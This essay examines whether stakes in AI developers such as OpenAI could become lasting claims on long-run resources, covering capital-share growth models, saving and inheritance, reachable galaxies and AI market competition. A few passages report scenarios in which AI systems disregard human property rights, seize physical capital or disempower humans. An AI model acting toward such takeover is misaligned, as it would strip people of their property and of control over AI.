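# Shareholders' claims on the long-run future after transformative AI

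## What the claim is and what it depends on

A share in a company entitles its holder to part of the company's profits. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect shares in a few AI developers, such as OpenAI, to become a lasting claim on a sizeable part of everything that people and machines will ever own. Their reasoning starts from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If machines come to do all the work, income goes to whoever owns the machines. Someone who holds a small stake in the right company at that moment could keep a steady or growing fraction of the world's wealth and leave it to heirs. If the economy later spreads beyond Earth, the same fraction would apply to planets, stars and galaxies. "Long-run resources" here means the matter, energy and territory, on Earth and in space, that anyone could use over the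 whole future.

### Where the claim came from

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave an early public version of the claim in a conversation with the journalist Connie Loizos, which went online on 18 May 2019. He said that if OpenAI built artificial general intelligence, a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, "maybe we could capture the light cone of all future value in the universe." A light cone is the region of space and time that light leaving a given point could ever reach, so the phrase covers everything humanity could ever affect. Altman was describing an outcome to avoid, and added that no single group of investors should have that. Two months earlier, OpenAI (2019) had announced a profit cap that limited its first round of investors to 100 times their money. *Not for Private Gain* (2025) quotes Altman's words and cites the recording, but gives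 the year as 2020. In this open letter, law professors, economists, former OpenAI employees and others urged two state attorneys general to stop a restructuring of the company.

Later writers treated the same outcome as a forecast. Around the start of 2025, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, examined an argument from another blog, No Set Gauge. According to that argument, once AI does all labour, including founding companies, nobody can rise by working. Everyone has equally good AI investment advice, so every fortune grows at about the same rate, and the distribution of wealth stays roughly as it was on the day of the transition. Shares in AI developers might multiply in value just before that day, and their holders would then stay rich for good. Alexander had doubts and listed eight ways the forecast could fail.

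In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went further. They argued that without a global and steeply progressive tax on capital, nearly everything will eventually belong to those who are wealthiest at the transition, specifically those who save the most and invest for the longest term. When Patel shared the essay, he described the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors as "controlling all the galaxies."

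By 2026 the worry had a popular name, the "permanent underclass", meaning the people who fail to acquire capital before their labour loses its value. The writer Jasmine Sun published a *New York Times* article on it on 30 April, which *Frozen in Place* excerpts. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing an interview with Sun, lists the wish to escape such an underclass among the motives of people who build advanced AI. Alexander thinks the fear mostly affects people in Silicon Valley who are already well off. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he reminded them that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth. Alexander concluded that their worst case is a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. The idea's popularity is not evidence that it is true, but if the belief moves AI developers to work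 faster, it has effects either way.

### Shares and capital income

A share is a residual claim, a right to what is left after the company has paid everyone else, including workers, suppliers, lenders and tax authorities. A share can therefore become worthless, but there is also no upper limit on what an ordinary share can pay. A share usually carries cash-flow rights, the right to money from the company, and voting rights, the right to vote on how the company is run. Founders who want to raise outside money without giving up control often sell cash-flow rights and keep most of the voting rights.

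A share does not give its holder ownership of the company's property. Someone who owns 1% of an airline, for example, cannot take one of its engines. So a share in an AI developer could lead to a claim on a galaxy in only two ways. Either the company acquires the galaxy and the holder keeps the share, or the holder takes money out and buys the galaxy separately. Both depend on somebody recognising a title to the galaxy.

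Money from shares is one form of capital income. Trammell and Patel define capital as everything productive besides labour, from the chair and scissors in a barber's shop to the equipment in a factory. Capital income is what owners earn from it as interest, rent, dividends and profits. The capital share, the fraction of total income that goes to owners of capital, has moved between 20 and 40 percent in developed countries. Workers have received the rest, partly because it has taken workers to make capital productive. A third hammer, for example, adds little for a person with two hands.

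Full automation would remove that limit. It means that capital is abundant and machines can make a close substitute for every good without human labour. Robots would then stay useful however many there were, and on Trammell and Patel's account the capital share would rise towards 1. The income on which shares are a claim would grow from about a third of the economy to nearly all of it. People without capital could no longer acquire it in the usual way, by earning wages and saving part of them. By Trammell and Patel's figures, 42% of Americans held no stocks in 2022.

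### Five conditions

Full automation by itself makes capital as a whole more important, but it does not favor any particular company's shareholders or determine who owns resources in space. A small stake in an AI developer would become a lasting share of long-run resources only if five further conditions were met.

1. The developer captures a large part of the gains from transformative AI. The gains could go instead to rival developers, to the owners of land and energy, or to customers through low prices. Astral Codex Ten recalls that computers failed to enrich IBM and the internet failed to enrich Yahoo.

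2. The holder's fraction survives dilution, which is the fall in a holder's fraction of a company when it issues new shares to others. A company that pays for data centres by selling new stock dilutes everyone who does not buy more of it.

3. The holder reinvests the wealth faster than others reinvest theirs. The relevant quantity is the saving rate, the fraction of income that an owner reinvests rather than spends. With equal returns, matching the average keeps the holder's fraction of world wealth level, and only beating the average makes it grow. Division among heirs works in the other direction: four children, each with four of their own, cut a fortune into sixteenths within two generations.

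4. Law or force turns wealth into title over new resources. Money can buy a rocket. Whether it also buys the place where the rocket lands depends on rules that somebody has to write and enforce, or on the means to keep others away.

5. AI systems, executives and states respect the title. Critics of the galaxy forecasts press hardest here, since a sufficiently powerful AI system would have no need to honour a human share register. Governments could also tax the wealth away, an outcome that Alexander considers fairly likely.

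The conditions affect one another. If a developer captured a large part of the world economy, every government would have a strong reason to tax it, nationalise it or split it up, so meeting the first condition makes the last harder to meet. A holder who has to fund a private army to secure a distant claim also has less left to reinvest.

### How many galaxies anyone could reach

The resources at stake are finite because the expansion of space is speeding up, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. That distance is the integral of 1/a(t) from today into the infinite future, where a(t) is the scale of the universe at time t relative to its scale now and the speed of light is set to 1. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) puts it at about 16.6 billion light-years, measured at the universe's present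 scale. The philosopher Toby Ord gets 16.5 billion.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the sphere inside this limit the affectable universe. Using an estimate of 0.0009 galaxies for every cube a million light-years on a side, he calculates that it contains around 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion because the density is uncertain. This is less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can in principle observe now. The total depends on the standard model of cosmology, and Ord sets aside the possibility that another civilisation reaches part of the affectable universe first.

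Twenty billion galaxies is the upper limit, for travel at the speed of light. Reachable volume grows with the cube of speed, so spacecraft that averaged a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth as many, about 20 million. A signal could return to Earth only from galaxies within half the limiting distance, and Ord puts only about 2 billion galaxies in that range. Owners who stayed on Earth could never receive income from the other nine tenths or learn of trespassers there. In roughly 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will cut off our Local Group of 55 galaxies from all the others.

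There is little physical reason, though, to settle quickly who should own the affectable universe. It loses about three of its 20 billion galaxies a year, so about 300 would be lost during a century of argument.

### A worked illustration

Take an investor who holds 1% of an AI developer today. All the numbers that follow are an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose that the company comes to own 5% of the world's capital, and that on the way it issues enough new shares to halve the investor's fraction:

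1% × ½ × 5% = 0.025% of world capital.

If all capital earned the same return, a stake of that size would bring in between 0.005% and 0.01% of world income at the historical capital share, and 0.025% under full automation. If the investor and the heirs also saved at the same rate as the average owner, keeping that fraction steady, and space went to owners in proportion to their wealth, they would receive 0.025% of 20 billion galaxies, or 5 million. Dividing the galaxies equally among the 8 billion people now alive would give each person 2.5.

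The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| What goes differently | Fraction of world capital | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.025% | 5 million |
| The developer owns 0.05% of world capital, not 5% | 0.00025% | 50,000 |
| Dilution leaves the investor a tenth of the original fraction, not half | 0.005% | 1 million |
| The investor's wealth grows one percentage point a year more slowly than the world's, for 1,000 years | about 0.000001% | about 230 |
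| Nobody can obtain title to anything in space | 0.025%, all of it on Earth | 0 |
| AI systems, executives or states disregard the title | 0 | 0 |

Poor capture of the gains and heavy dilution reduce the result in proportion, but it starts so large that it would still be large after a substantial reduction. A gap in saving, however, compounds. After 1,000 years it leaves the investor with a few hundred galaxies, and after 2,000 years with about a hundredth of one, which is still some 500 million stars on Ord's lowest count. Settling distant galaxies would take at least millions of years, so a difference in saving too small to notice in one lifetime would decide who owned what at the end.

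The claim would still be large if spacecraft were slow. At a tenth of light speed, it would cover 5,000 galaxies instead of 5 million. If nobody ever left the Milky Way, the same fraction would come to 100 million stars, based on Astral Codex Ten's figure of about 400 billion stars in the galaxy.

A larger stake cannot make up for a lack of title. If the estimate of the developer's share of world capital is a thousand times too high, the investor still has 5,000 galaxies. If private title in space is not recognised, the investor has none, and if the shares themselves are disregarded, the investor has nothing on Earth either. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 5 million galaxies also has an expected value of 5,000 galaxies, but the investor would never hold 5,000 and would have none in 999 cases out of 1,000.

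## What growth models say about who ends up owning capital

In the illustration above, an investor's heirs kept a constant share of the world's capital as long as they saved at the average rate. Hardly any real fortune has lasted that way. Growth models show how output, wages and capital develop under a few assumptions about production and saving, so they can help identify what prevents fortunes from lasting today and whether AI would remove that obstacle.

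### Why 1% does not stay 1% today

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2014) began *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* with a model he called naive. In this model, next year's resources come mostly from this year's, and whoever controls resources also controls what they produce. If every holder reinvests everything, total resources grow but shares stay constant, so someone who has 1% now will still have 1% for a very long time. If some holders spend instead, their share shrinks until extremely patient holders have nearly everything, after which shares stay constant again.

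Christiano counted resources by the values they serve, which could be anything from a moral theory to one person's self-interest. On this measure, a fortune that passes to an heir with different aims no longer counts toward the original owner's values, even if the family keeps the money.

Real fortunes do not follow this model. Christiano thought that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had only a small or unpredictable effect on today's world. In his view, the main reason is that people are the world's most important resource, and nobody, however rich, controls the people of the next generation. He drew four consequences from this and suggested how machine intelligence might reverse each one.

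Children do not reliably share their parents' values, and adults change their own. But the owner of a machine could probably eventually set its values directly. If 1% of the machines in one generation served an owner's values, 1% of the next generation would too.

Most income goes to workers, so someone who holds 1% of all capital collects only about 0.3% of world output. Their share of capital shrinks unless they also earn a matching share of wages. If machines did the work, that person would own about 1% of the machines and collect about 1% of the income that now goes to workers.

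States tax or confiscate large capital incomes, which could reduce an owner's share. Christiano's answer was that machines that argue as persuasively as people might win political representation, at least in some states. If 1% of those machines had the owner's values, he saw no particular reason to expect politics to reduce that share.

Owners also die, and they leave their money to managers who only roughly share their aims, so the aims drift a little with each handover. An owner could instead design a machine manager with exactly the owner's aims, and copies of it could work indefinitely.

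The argument about wages is the strongest of the four, because it follows almost by definition from full automation. The arguments about values and managers depend on a reliable way to give an AI system the aims its owner wants, which developers do not yet have. The argument about politics depends on machines voting and on the law letting owners build as many machine voters as they can afford. If only people can vote, a government would have at least as much reason to tax a large fortune as it has now.

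The point about wages can also be made exact. Take an owner who lives on capital income alone and earns the same return as everybody else. That owner's fraction of all capital stays level if

owner's saving rate = fraction of world output that the world reinvests ÷ capital share.

Suppose the world reinvests 25% of its output. At a capital share of 30%, an owner has to reinvest 83% of income to keep the same fraction of the world's capital, because wage earners are buying capital too. The required rate falls to 36% at a capital share of 70%, and to 25% under full automation, the same as everyone else's. Christiano's claim that someone with 1% of the world's capital must end up with a smaller fraction is strictly true only when the world reinvests a larger fraction of its output than the capital share, which means more than 30% if the capital share is 30%. A very thrifty owner can therefore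 keep the same fraction even today, and full automation would make ordinary thrift enough.

Christiano also answered the objection that owners lose some of what they create to accidents and to lucky strangers. He replied that losses from plain destruction only lower the growth rate for everyone. A world that would grow 2% a year but loses 1% of its stuff grows 1%. When a lucky stranger gains what the owner loses, he argued, being in a position to get lucky is a kind of investment, and an owner of 5% of the world's resources can own 5% of those positions. This second reply works only if investors can buy a share of every such position. If the biggest windfalls go to the founders of new companies and the few investors they let in, other owners can't get a proportional share with money alone.

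### How the capital share could reach 1

When Christiano published this on his blog in May 2014, he did not explain how wages would disappear. Trammell and Patel explained that step in December 2025. They started from Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013), which argues that the rich save more and earn higher returns than the poor, so inequality grows over generations until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it.

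Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital accumulation used to correct itself. As long as machines need workers, extra machines earn less and less, and workers become more valuable. Trammell and Patel compare capital to water in a desert, where the few people who own oases can charge a great deal. One owner gains by digging another well, but if all the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls further than the quantity rises, and the benefit goes to everyone who drinks it.

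Economists usually write this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Output Y depends on capital K and labour L:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on capital. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms swap one input for the other: when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms use about σ% more capital per worker. If each unit of capital earns what it adds to output, then

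capital share = a(K/L)^ρ ÷ [a(K/L)^ρ + 1 − a].

If σ is above 1, capital and labour are gross substitutes, so adding more of one raises its share of income. In this case ρ is positive, and as capital per worker, K/L, grows without bound, the term with K/L grows far larger than the constant 1 − a and the capital share tends to 1. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the same term shrinks towards 0 as K/L grows, and the capital share also tends to 0. If σ is exactly 1, the capital share stays at a, however much capital there is.

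The table starts from a capital share of one third and shows where it goes as capital per worker multiplies.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the capital per worker | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.05% | 0.00005% |
| 0.8 | 22% | 8% | 1.6% |
| 1.2 | 42% | 61% | 83% |
| 2 | 61% | 94% | 99.8% |

With an elasticity slightly above 1, the economy approaches the limit very slowly. After a millionfold increase in capital per worker, an economy with an elasticity of 1.2 would still pay 17% of its income to workers. A collapsing labour share also doesn't have to make workers poorer. With an elasticity of 2 and a thousand times the capital, the wage in this formula is about 11 times its starting level, while the workers' share has fallen from two thirds to 6%. Trammell and Patel accept this and note that wages under full automation could be very high.

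The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour seems to have been below 1 so far. Trammell and Patel rely mainly on a literature review by Knoblach and colleagues (2019), which covers 2,419 estimates from 77 studies dated 1961 to 2017 and finds that, at least for the United States, capital does not easily replace labour. Three other facts are consistent with this. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors mostly look for ways to save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input. And frontier economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries, but if labour had not been a bottleneck, each advance in technology could have raised the growth rate permanently.

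Piketty's evidence against an elasticity below 1 was that the capital share dipped in Britain and France in the middle of the twentieth century, when both had unusually little capital. With an elasticity below 1, the share should have risen. Trammell and Patel answer that both countries regulated capital heavily in those years. They add that the pattern reverses when the economist Matthew Rognlie recalculates it without housing and corrects for depreciation and prices.

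The share of US national income that goes to labour has fallen markedly since the 1980s, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026), and was at a record low by September 2026, according to Roytburg's *'I don't think there's a floor'* (2026). But Wossnig points out in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) that Rognlie traced much of the measured rise in the capital share to housing and to the markups that firms charge over their costs, neither of which has much to do with machines replacing people. The fall in labour's share therefore does not by itself show that the elasticity has crossed 1.

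These measurements all come from economies that needed workers, so none of them can settle what the elasticity would be under full automation. Trammell and Patel have no data on that case, only their argument that robots that need no operators would stay useful however many there were. They also describe how the argument would fail. If AI made nearly everything cheap but a few valued goods still needed people, spending would move towards those goods, and labour's share of income could rise. Economists call this the Baumol effect. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) sets out a range of models in which AI might end the labour share's long stability, and that range is a reason not to treat any one of them as the forecast.

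### Saving, returns and risk

Once nearly all income comes from capital, the distribution of income matches the distribution of wealth. Inequality in both is usually measured by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel reason that if nearly all income came from capital and everyone held their wealth in the same index fund, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75.

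Inequality would probably rise further, because rich and poor people own different kinds of capital. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house doesn't help make chips or robots. Stocks would gain far more value, and the richest 1% of households hold 54% of publicly traded stock, while the poorer half hold 1%. Trammell and Patel use 0.95 as an example of where the income Gini might settle. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

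They argue that inequality would stay at that level only if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved at the same rate, earned the same return and had no shocks to their wealth. Christiano's standstill depends on the same conditions, so a lasting difference in saving or returns would end it.

How fast depends on arithmetic that anyone can check. Suppose that one holder has 1% of world wealth, that this holder's wealth grows at a yearly rate g, and that everyone else's grows at h. The holder starts with one ninety-ninth of what the others have, so drawing level takes

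years to reach 50% = ln 99 ÷ ln[(1 + g)/(1 + h)].

If everyone earns the same return, a holder who reinvests all of it will own a growing share of capital when others reinvest only nine tenths. If the holder's capital grows at 10% a year and the others' at 9%, the holder's share takes about 500 years to rise from 1% to 50%. In a faster-growing economy, where those rates are 100% and 90%, it takes about 90 years. In each case, going from 50% to 99% takes the same time again.

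By the time the holder reached 50%, the world would be about 10^19 times as rich as at the start in the slow case and about 10^25 times as rich in the fast case. In the fast case, nobody could yet have travelled more than 90 light-years from Earth. Growth would run out of matter and energy before the holder reached 50%, unless almost all of that wealth consisted of better goods rather than more goods.

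Trammell and Patel mention in passing that owners of natural resources now receive around 5% of world income. They expect this share to stay low for a long time, but presumably to approach 100% once solar panels and robot factories fill the world. The income would then go to whoever owned the sites and materials, so a patient owner of machines would keep the lead only by having bought those too. A claim on long-run resources is a claim on such sites and materials.

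Some people earn higher returns than others, for reasons that better technology may or may not remove. Good investment management has fixed costs, so it benefits large fortunes more. From 1980 to 2010, the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns, and returns rose with endowment size. Some of the fastest-growing companies are also closed to small investors. Trammell and Patel expect AI to give equally good investment advice to everyone who spends the same amount on it, which would remove the advantage of talent but not that of a larger fortune.

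New companies now take business from established ones, and their founders and early employees get part of the gain, so each generation produces fortunes that did not come from the previous one. This source of turnover in wealth would also disappear if the entrepreneurs were machines that somebody already owned.

Spending by heirs would be the main remaining limit on the growth of fortunes. Today a spendthrift's children can work and save, but under full automation they would have nothing to rebuild with, so Trammell and Patel expect families to make more use of trusts that prevent heirs from spending wealth quickly. Charitable foundations could also grow. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets a year, which constrains their growth when returns are near 5%. If returns were 100%, they could reinvest 95% of their income.

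How much risk people take matters as much as how much they save. The Kelly rule for uncertain investments is to stake the amount that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. For example, a yearly bet that pays back three times the stake or nothing, with equal odds, gains 50% on average. But if 1,024 people stake everything on it every year, about 1,023 will be broke after ten years, and the high average comes from the one who won every time. Someone who stakes half of their wealth each year and wins as often as they lose ends up where they began. The Kelly stake is a quarter of wealth, which yields growth of about 6% a year with equal wins and losses. A 5% stake yields about 2%.

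Setting aside some technicalities, Trammell and Patel's general result assumes that everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, and that at least some people invest roughly according to the Kelly criterion. Then, for any fraction below 100%, the probability that the Kelly investors own at least that fraction of the world tends to 1 over time. If the rich have access to better investments, the people who end up owning nearly everything come only from those who were richest at the start.

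The result gives no date, and it applies to a group of investors, not any particular member. It also counts against the simplest picture of an AI shareholder, who buys one stock and never sells, because that is close to staking everything on the bet every year. A holder would do better to diversify once the company had grown, and their wealth would then no longer depend on that company. But for people who are not already among the richest, Trammell and Patel recommend unusually risky investments, since nothing else could let them catch up, though they add that such people will probably lose everything.

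### Whether accumulation would stop

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (8 January 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht objects to the step from "capital will replace labour more easily" to "capital will take everything". He points out that a rising capital share need not reach 100%. It could go from 30% to 70% and stop there. Labour's share will vanish only if machines replace people perfectly, leaving no task at which a person has even a comparative advantage, or if capital keeps accumulating faster than labour for ever.

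Savers keep adding capital only while its return covers the loss of value from wear and obsolescence and also compensates them for waiting. Albrecht puts that compensation at 3% to 5% a year. Fast progress makes machines better at replacing workers, but it also makes existing machines obsolete sooner. He considers it plausible that advanced AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year. With 3% for waiting, accumulation can continue indefinitely only if each new machine returns at least 33% a year, however much capital already exists. If the return ever drops below that, accumulation stops and workers keep a share of income.

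The CES formula supports the objection. If capital is worth three years of output and earns a third of income, it returns about 11% a year before depreciation. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, well above 1, that return falls towards a floor of 3.7% as capital accumulates. But even with ordinary machines that lose 5% of their value a year and savers who want 3% after depreciation, accumulation stops once the return falls to 8%. At that point capital per worker has only tripled, and the capital share has reached 46%. To keep the return above 8% however much capital accumulates, technology would have to make capital more than twice as productive. Keeping it above Albrecht's 33% would require capital to become about nine times as productive.

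Trammell and Patel answer each of Albrecht's routes. Full automation in their sense requires only close substitutes, not perfect ones, and in a note of 9 January they added that people may go on working under it. On accumulation, they expect returns in an automated economy to be many times higher than 5%. A factory complex that built a copy of itself within a year would return about 100%, well above a 33% hurdle. Albrecht is right to treat this as a quantitative question, because it depends on how fast robot factories can copy themselves, and none yet do. Trammell himself thinks a continual shift towards new goods might slow or even block capital-driven growth, though he doubts it would do so permanently.

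The part of Albrecht's hurdle that comes from savers' impatience would probably fall on its own, though the part that comes from obsolescence would remain. The 3% to 5% reflects the patience of today's savers, and he concedes that savers may become more patient as they grow richer. If the most patient also come to own most of the capital, as in the example of the 1% holder, the people deciding whether to build another machine will be those who accept the lowest return for waiting.

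Where does this leave somebody with a stake in 2026? Even if Albrecht is right and the capital share stops at 70%, capital would receive about twice as much of the world's income as it does now, and an owner could keep a level fraction of it by reinvesting 36% of income instead of 83%. What would change is the position of everyone else. People with wages can save and buy their way in, so the distribution on the day of the transition would not be final. (Albrecht also argues that in such a world a tax on capital would come out of wages.)

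### AI shareholders among the owners

The argument so far concerns owners of capital in general. Two papers from 2026 distinguish owners of AI from other owners of capital, and reach quite different conclusions.

Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, simulated 2,000 households over 600 periods as the share of tasks done by machines rose from about half to about 95%. He kept the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.6, in line with the historical evidence. Capital's share of income rises in his model because machines take over more tasks, even though the elasticity stays below 1. A large capital share therefore does not depend on the elasticity, over which Trammell, Patel and Piketty disagree.

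Wealth in the simulation concentrates because some households persistently earn higher returns than others. Wossnig set the standard deviation of returns across households at five percentage points, based on real household data, and then varied it.

| Spread of returns between households | Gini coefficient for wealth | Wealth of the richest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | 0.44 | 12% |
| 5 percentage points | 0.63 | 24% |
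| 7 percentage points | 0.75 | 39% |

The spread of returns affected the result more than any other parameter he tested. In every case, the distribution stabilized rather than continuing towards a single owner. This is because he assumes that 2% of households die out in each period and are replaced by newcomers with little wealth, so no fortune compounds for long. Trammell and Patel get their spiral by assuming the opposite, that heirs or trusts keep the money together. The two works therefore disagree mostly about inheritance, and neither provides evidence on how families and trusts would behave in an automated economy.

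Wossnig then let the owner of the AI models charge more than the cost of running them. He set this rent at a quarter of the value that cognitive work and AI compute produce together, or about 13% of all output. If the owner is abroad and nobody taxes the rent, the owner uses it to buy up the country's capital year after year and ends with roughly 70% of it. If the rent grows as automation spreads, that share approaches 100%. Of all the results in these models, this comes closest to the claim about AI developers. It implies that a company taking 13% of output every year will eventually own most of the capital in an economy where most people spend most of their income.

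Wossnig says the size of the rent is an assumption. He based it loosely on markups in other industries and noted that leading AI developers were still running at a loss. The 70% also depends on the foreign owner using the rent only to buy assets in the country that pays it. If the owner or its shareholders spent it on that country's goods instead, the owner would acquire fewer assets.

The effect nearly disappears when the owner is domestic. The Gini coefficient for wealth is 0.60, compared with 0.54 when the owner is foreign, and the richest 1% hold about 17% of wealth in both cases. But in the domestic case, the simulation distributes the rent to households in proportion to all the shares they own, as if everyone held their stake in the AI developers through an index fund. Real stakes in those companies are far more concentrated, so the simulation cannot show what would happen to the people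 who hold them.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, draw the line in another place, between software and hardware. In their model, output needs both physical capital and cognitive work:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI)).

K is physical capital, including computer chips and robots, H is human cognitive work, and AI is the work of AI software. K and cognitive work are complements, since robots and instructions are useless without each other. The relation between H and AI inside the brackets varies.

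As long as some essential tasks still need people, AI software's share of income rises for a while and then falls back towards zero, leaving people and physical capital to divide the income. When AI can do every essential task, the human share goes to zero. The software share also goes to zero, perhaps after a temporary surge, because software can be copied onto every available chip. Chips and robots are harder to copy, so they become the bottleneck, and the share of physical capital tends to 1.

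Under the paper's formula, physical capital's share reaches that limit of 1 only if cognitive work keeps growing faster than the hardware. But Growiec and colleagues also assume that the two grow at the same rate in the long run. Under that assumption, the formula gives physical capital a constant share below 1, and the owners of software receive the rest.

Growiec and colleagues assume that the distribution of ownership within each kind of capital stays fixed. In their model, overall inequality therefore settles at the level of inequality in chips, robots and other physical capital, rather than rising indefinitely. They expect it to exceed that level temporarily, because ownership of AI services is more concentrated than ownership of any other kind of capital.

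All of these models also assume that someone enforces property rights. An equation that multiplies an owner's capital by 1.1 each year leaves out the chance that whoever runs the machines stops handing over the proceeds. Growiec and colleagues describe an economy in which AI disregards human property and takes all physical capital, but they set it aside before comparing policies. Christiano expected the transition to settle the distribution of influence, but warned that influence might shift to machines with alien values while it was under way. Beren (2024) goes further in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, arguing that people would not stay in charge by default in a competitive AI economy, even if they owned all the capital at the beginning.

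If owners do keep their property, the split between software and hardware matters a great deal to shareholders in a company like OpenAI. If Growiec and colleagues are right about the limit, a developer that owned only its models and rented its chips would see its share of world income shrink towards zero, however good the models were. Its shareholders would do well in the long run only if, while software profits were high, the company used them to buy chips, robots and power plants, or paid them out so that shareholders could buy these assets themselves.

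## Whether AI developers would capture the gains: industry data and asset prices

An AI developer needs software profits before it can use them to buy chips and power plants, but firms that introduce a new technology usually keep very little of its value. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value that new technology added to the American economy outside farming between 1948 and 2001. He counted any profit above the ordinary return on capital as the innovator's gain. By his estimates, innovators start with around 7% of the benefit, and their extra profit then shrinks by about a fifth each year as others imitate them. Customers get most of the rest through lower prices.

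Nordhaus's 2.2% is an average over a whole economy, and only one firm would need to exceed it to gain a lasting claim on the world. If AI added as much output as the world produces today, about $110 trillion a year, even 2.2% of the gain would be $2.4 trillion a year. Only the most successful technology firms now earn as much as $100 billion a year.

### Revenue, losses and capital

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, collect financial figures for the leading AI developers up to early 2026. OpenAI was on course for more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025, and by March 2026 its revenue was running at over $25 billion a year, with Anthropic catching up. Goldstein and Salib roughly estimate that a model like GPT-5 might cost $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run for its users, so its revenue more than covers these costs. Yet the leading AI companies were still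 making large losses, probably because of their spending on research and growth.

How worrying those losses are depends on how long a model keeps earning. If an old model stays profitable for years, the money spent on its successor is an investment that the company could stop making. If customers leave as soon as a rival has something better, training is a running cost, and the profit on each model overstates how profitable the company is.

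Outside investors have covered the difference. In February 2026, OpenAI raised $110 billion from investors including Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, more than four years of sales at its March rate. Anthropic raised $30 billion that month at a valuation of $380 billion, so the new investors got just under 8% of the company. Eight or nine rounds on those terms would halve an early shareholder's percentage of the company, the same dilution as in the worked illustration at the start.

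### Scale and imitation

Training a model costs a great deal, and answering one more question with it costs very little. That pattern can produce a natural monopoly, an industry that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. If C is the cost of producing a given quantity, and two firms would produce Q₁ and Q₂, the condition is

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

Vipra and Korinek conclude in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that one or a few firms already control parts of the AI supply chain. Users might add to the leader's advantage, because their conversations supply data for improving the model, and a better model attracts more users.

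Both works appeared before it was obvious that AI models could be imitated cheaply. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had trained a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million, and it let anyone copy the model. That figure excludes the research that made V3 possible, but later imitators do not have to repeat that research. Goldstein and Salib estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about six months behind the best closed ones.

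They give two reasons to expect the gap to stay small. First, the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months. Second, capability rises slowly with computing power, so a follower can use far less of it and still come close. If, for illustration, a model's error were proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would have an error only 12% higher. Few people would pay much to avoid the extra error when drafting an email, but a company designing a drug might.

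Goldstein and Salib compare the AI industry to an imaginary nineteenth century in which the cost of laying railway track halved every eight months. Within four years, a competitor could build the same line for 1/64 of the price, so the first railway's head start would be worth little. The comparison works best for a railway that has stopped building, whereas the research group Epoch AI found in 2024 that the computing cost of the largest AI training runs was doubling every eight months. Competitors can match older models cheaply, while the leader pays more and more to develop new ones and can charge a high price only for capabilities that nobody else has matched.

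Some temporary profit of this kind may be necessary for innovation. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt showed that firms innovate most when they face competition but can still profit from a lead. Goldstein and Salib think the AI market may already be close to that point. If so, shareholders would own a series of short monopolies, and the profits from each would have to fund the next.

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that users' data matter much. Developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the behaviour that leads to correct answers. This depends more on well-designed problems than on customers. Users also have preferences between products, and some may keep paying for two or three. Barnett (2026) adds that large platforms compete with one another and with developers that specialise in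 one part of the business.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the ease of copying. It argues that competition drives the price of information towards zero, so only firms with enough capital to exploit information and enough market power to control it can profit from it. Any two such firms would be stronger together, so concentration has no natural limit. The paper calls the extreme case, in which one or very few actors hold the capital and the information, a "capital singularity". But a trained model is also information, and the paper notes that AI laboratories try to train on the output of leading rivals. Ease of copying therefore hurts AI developers as well as the writers and researchers whose work they use.

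### How much a six-month lead is worth

The argument that competition would limit AI developers' gains depends on followers staying about six months behind, and on six months being a short time. In an economy that grows 3% a year, a six-month lead is worth about 1.5% of output. If output doubled every month, the leader would be 64 times as large as a follower six months behind.

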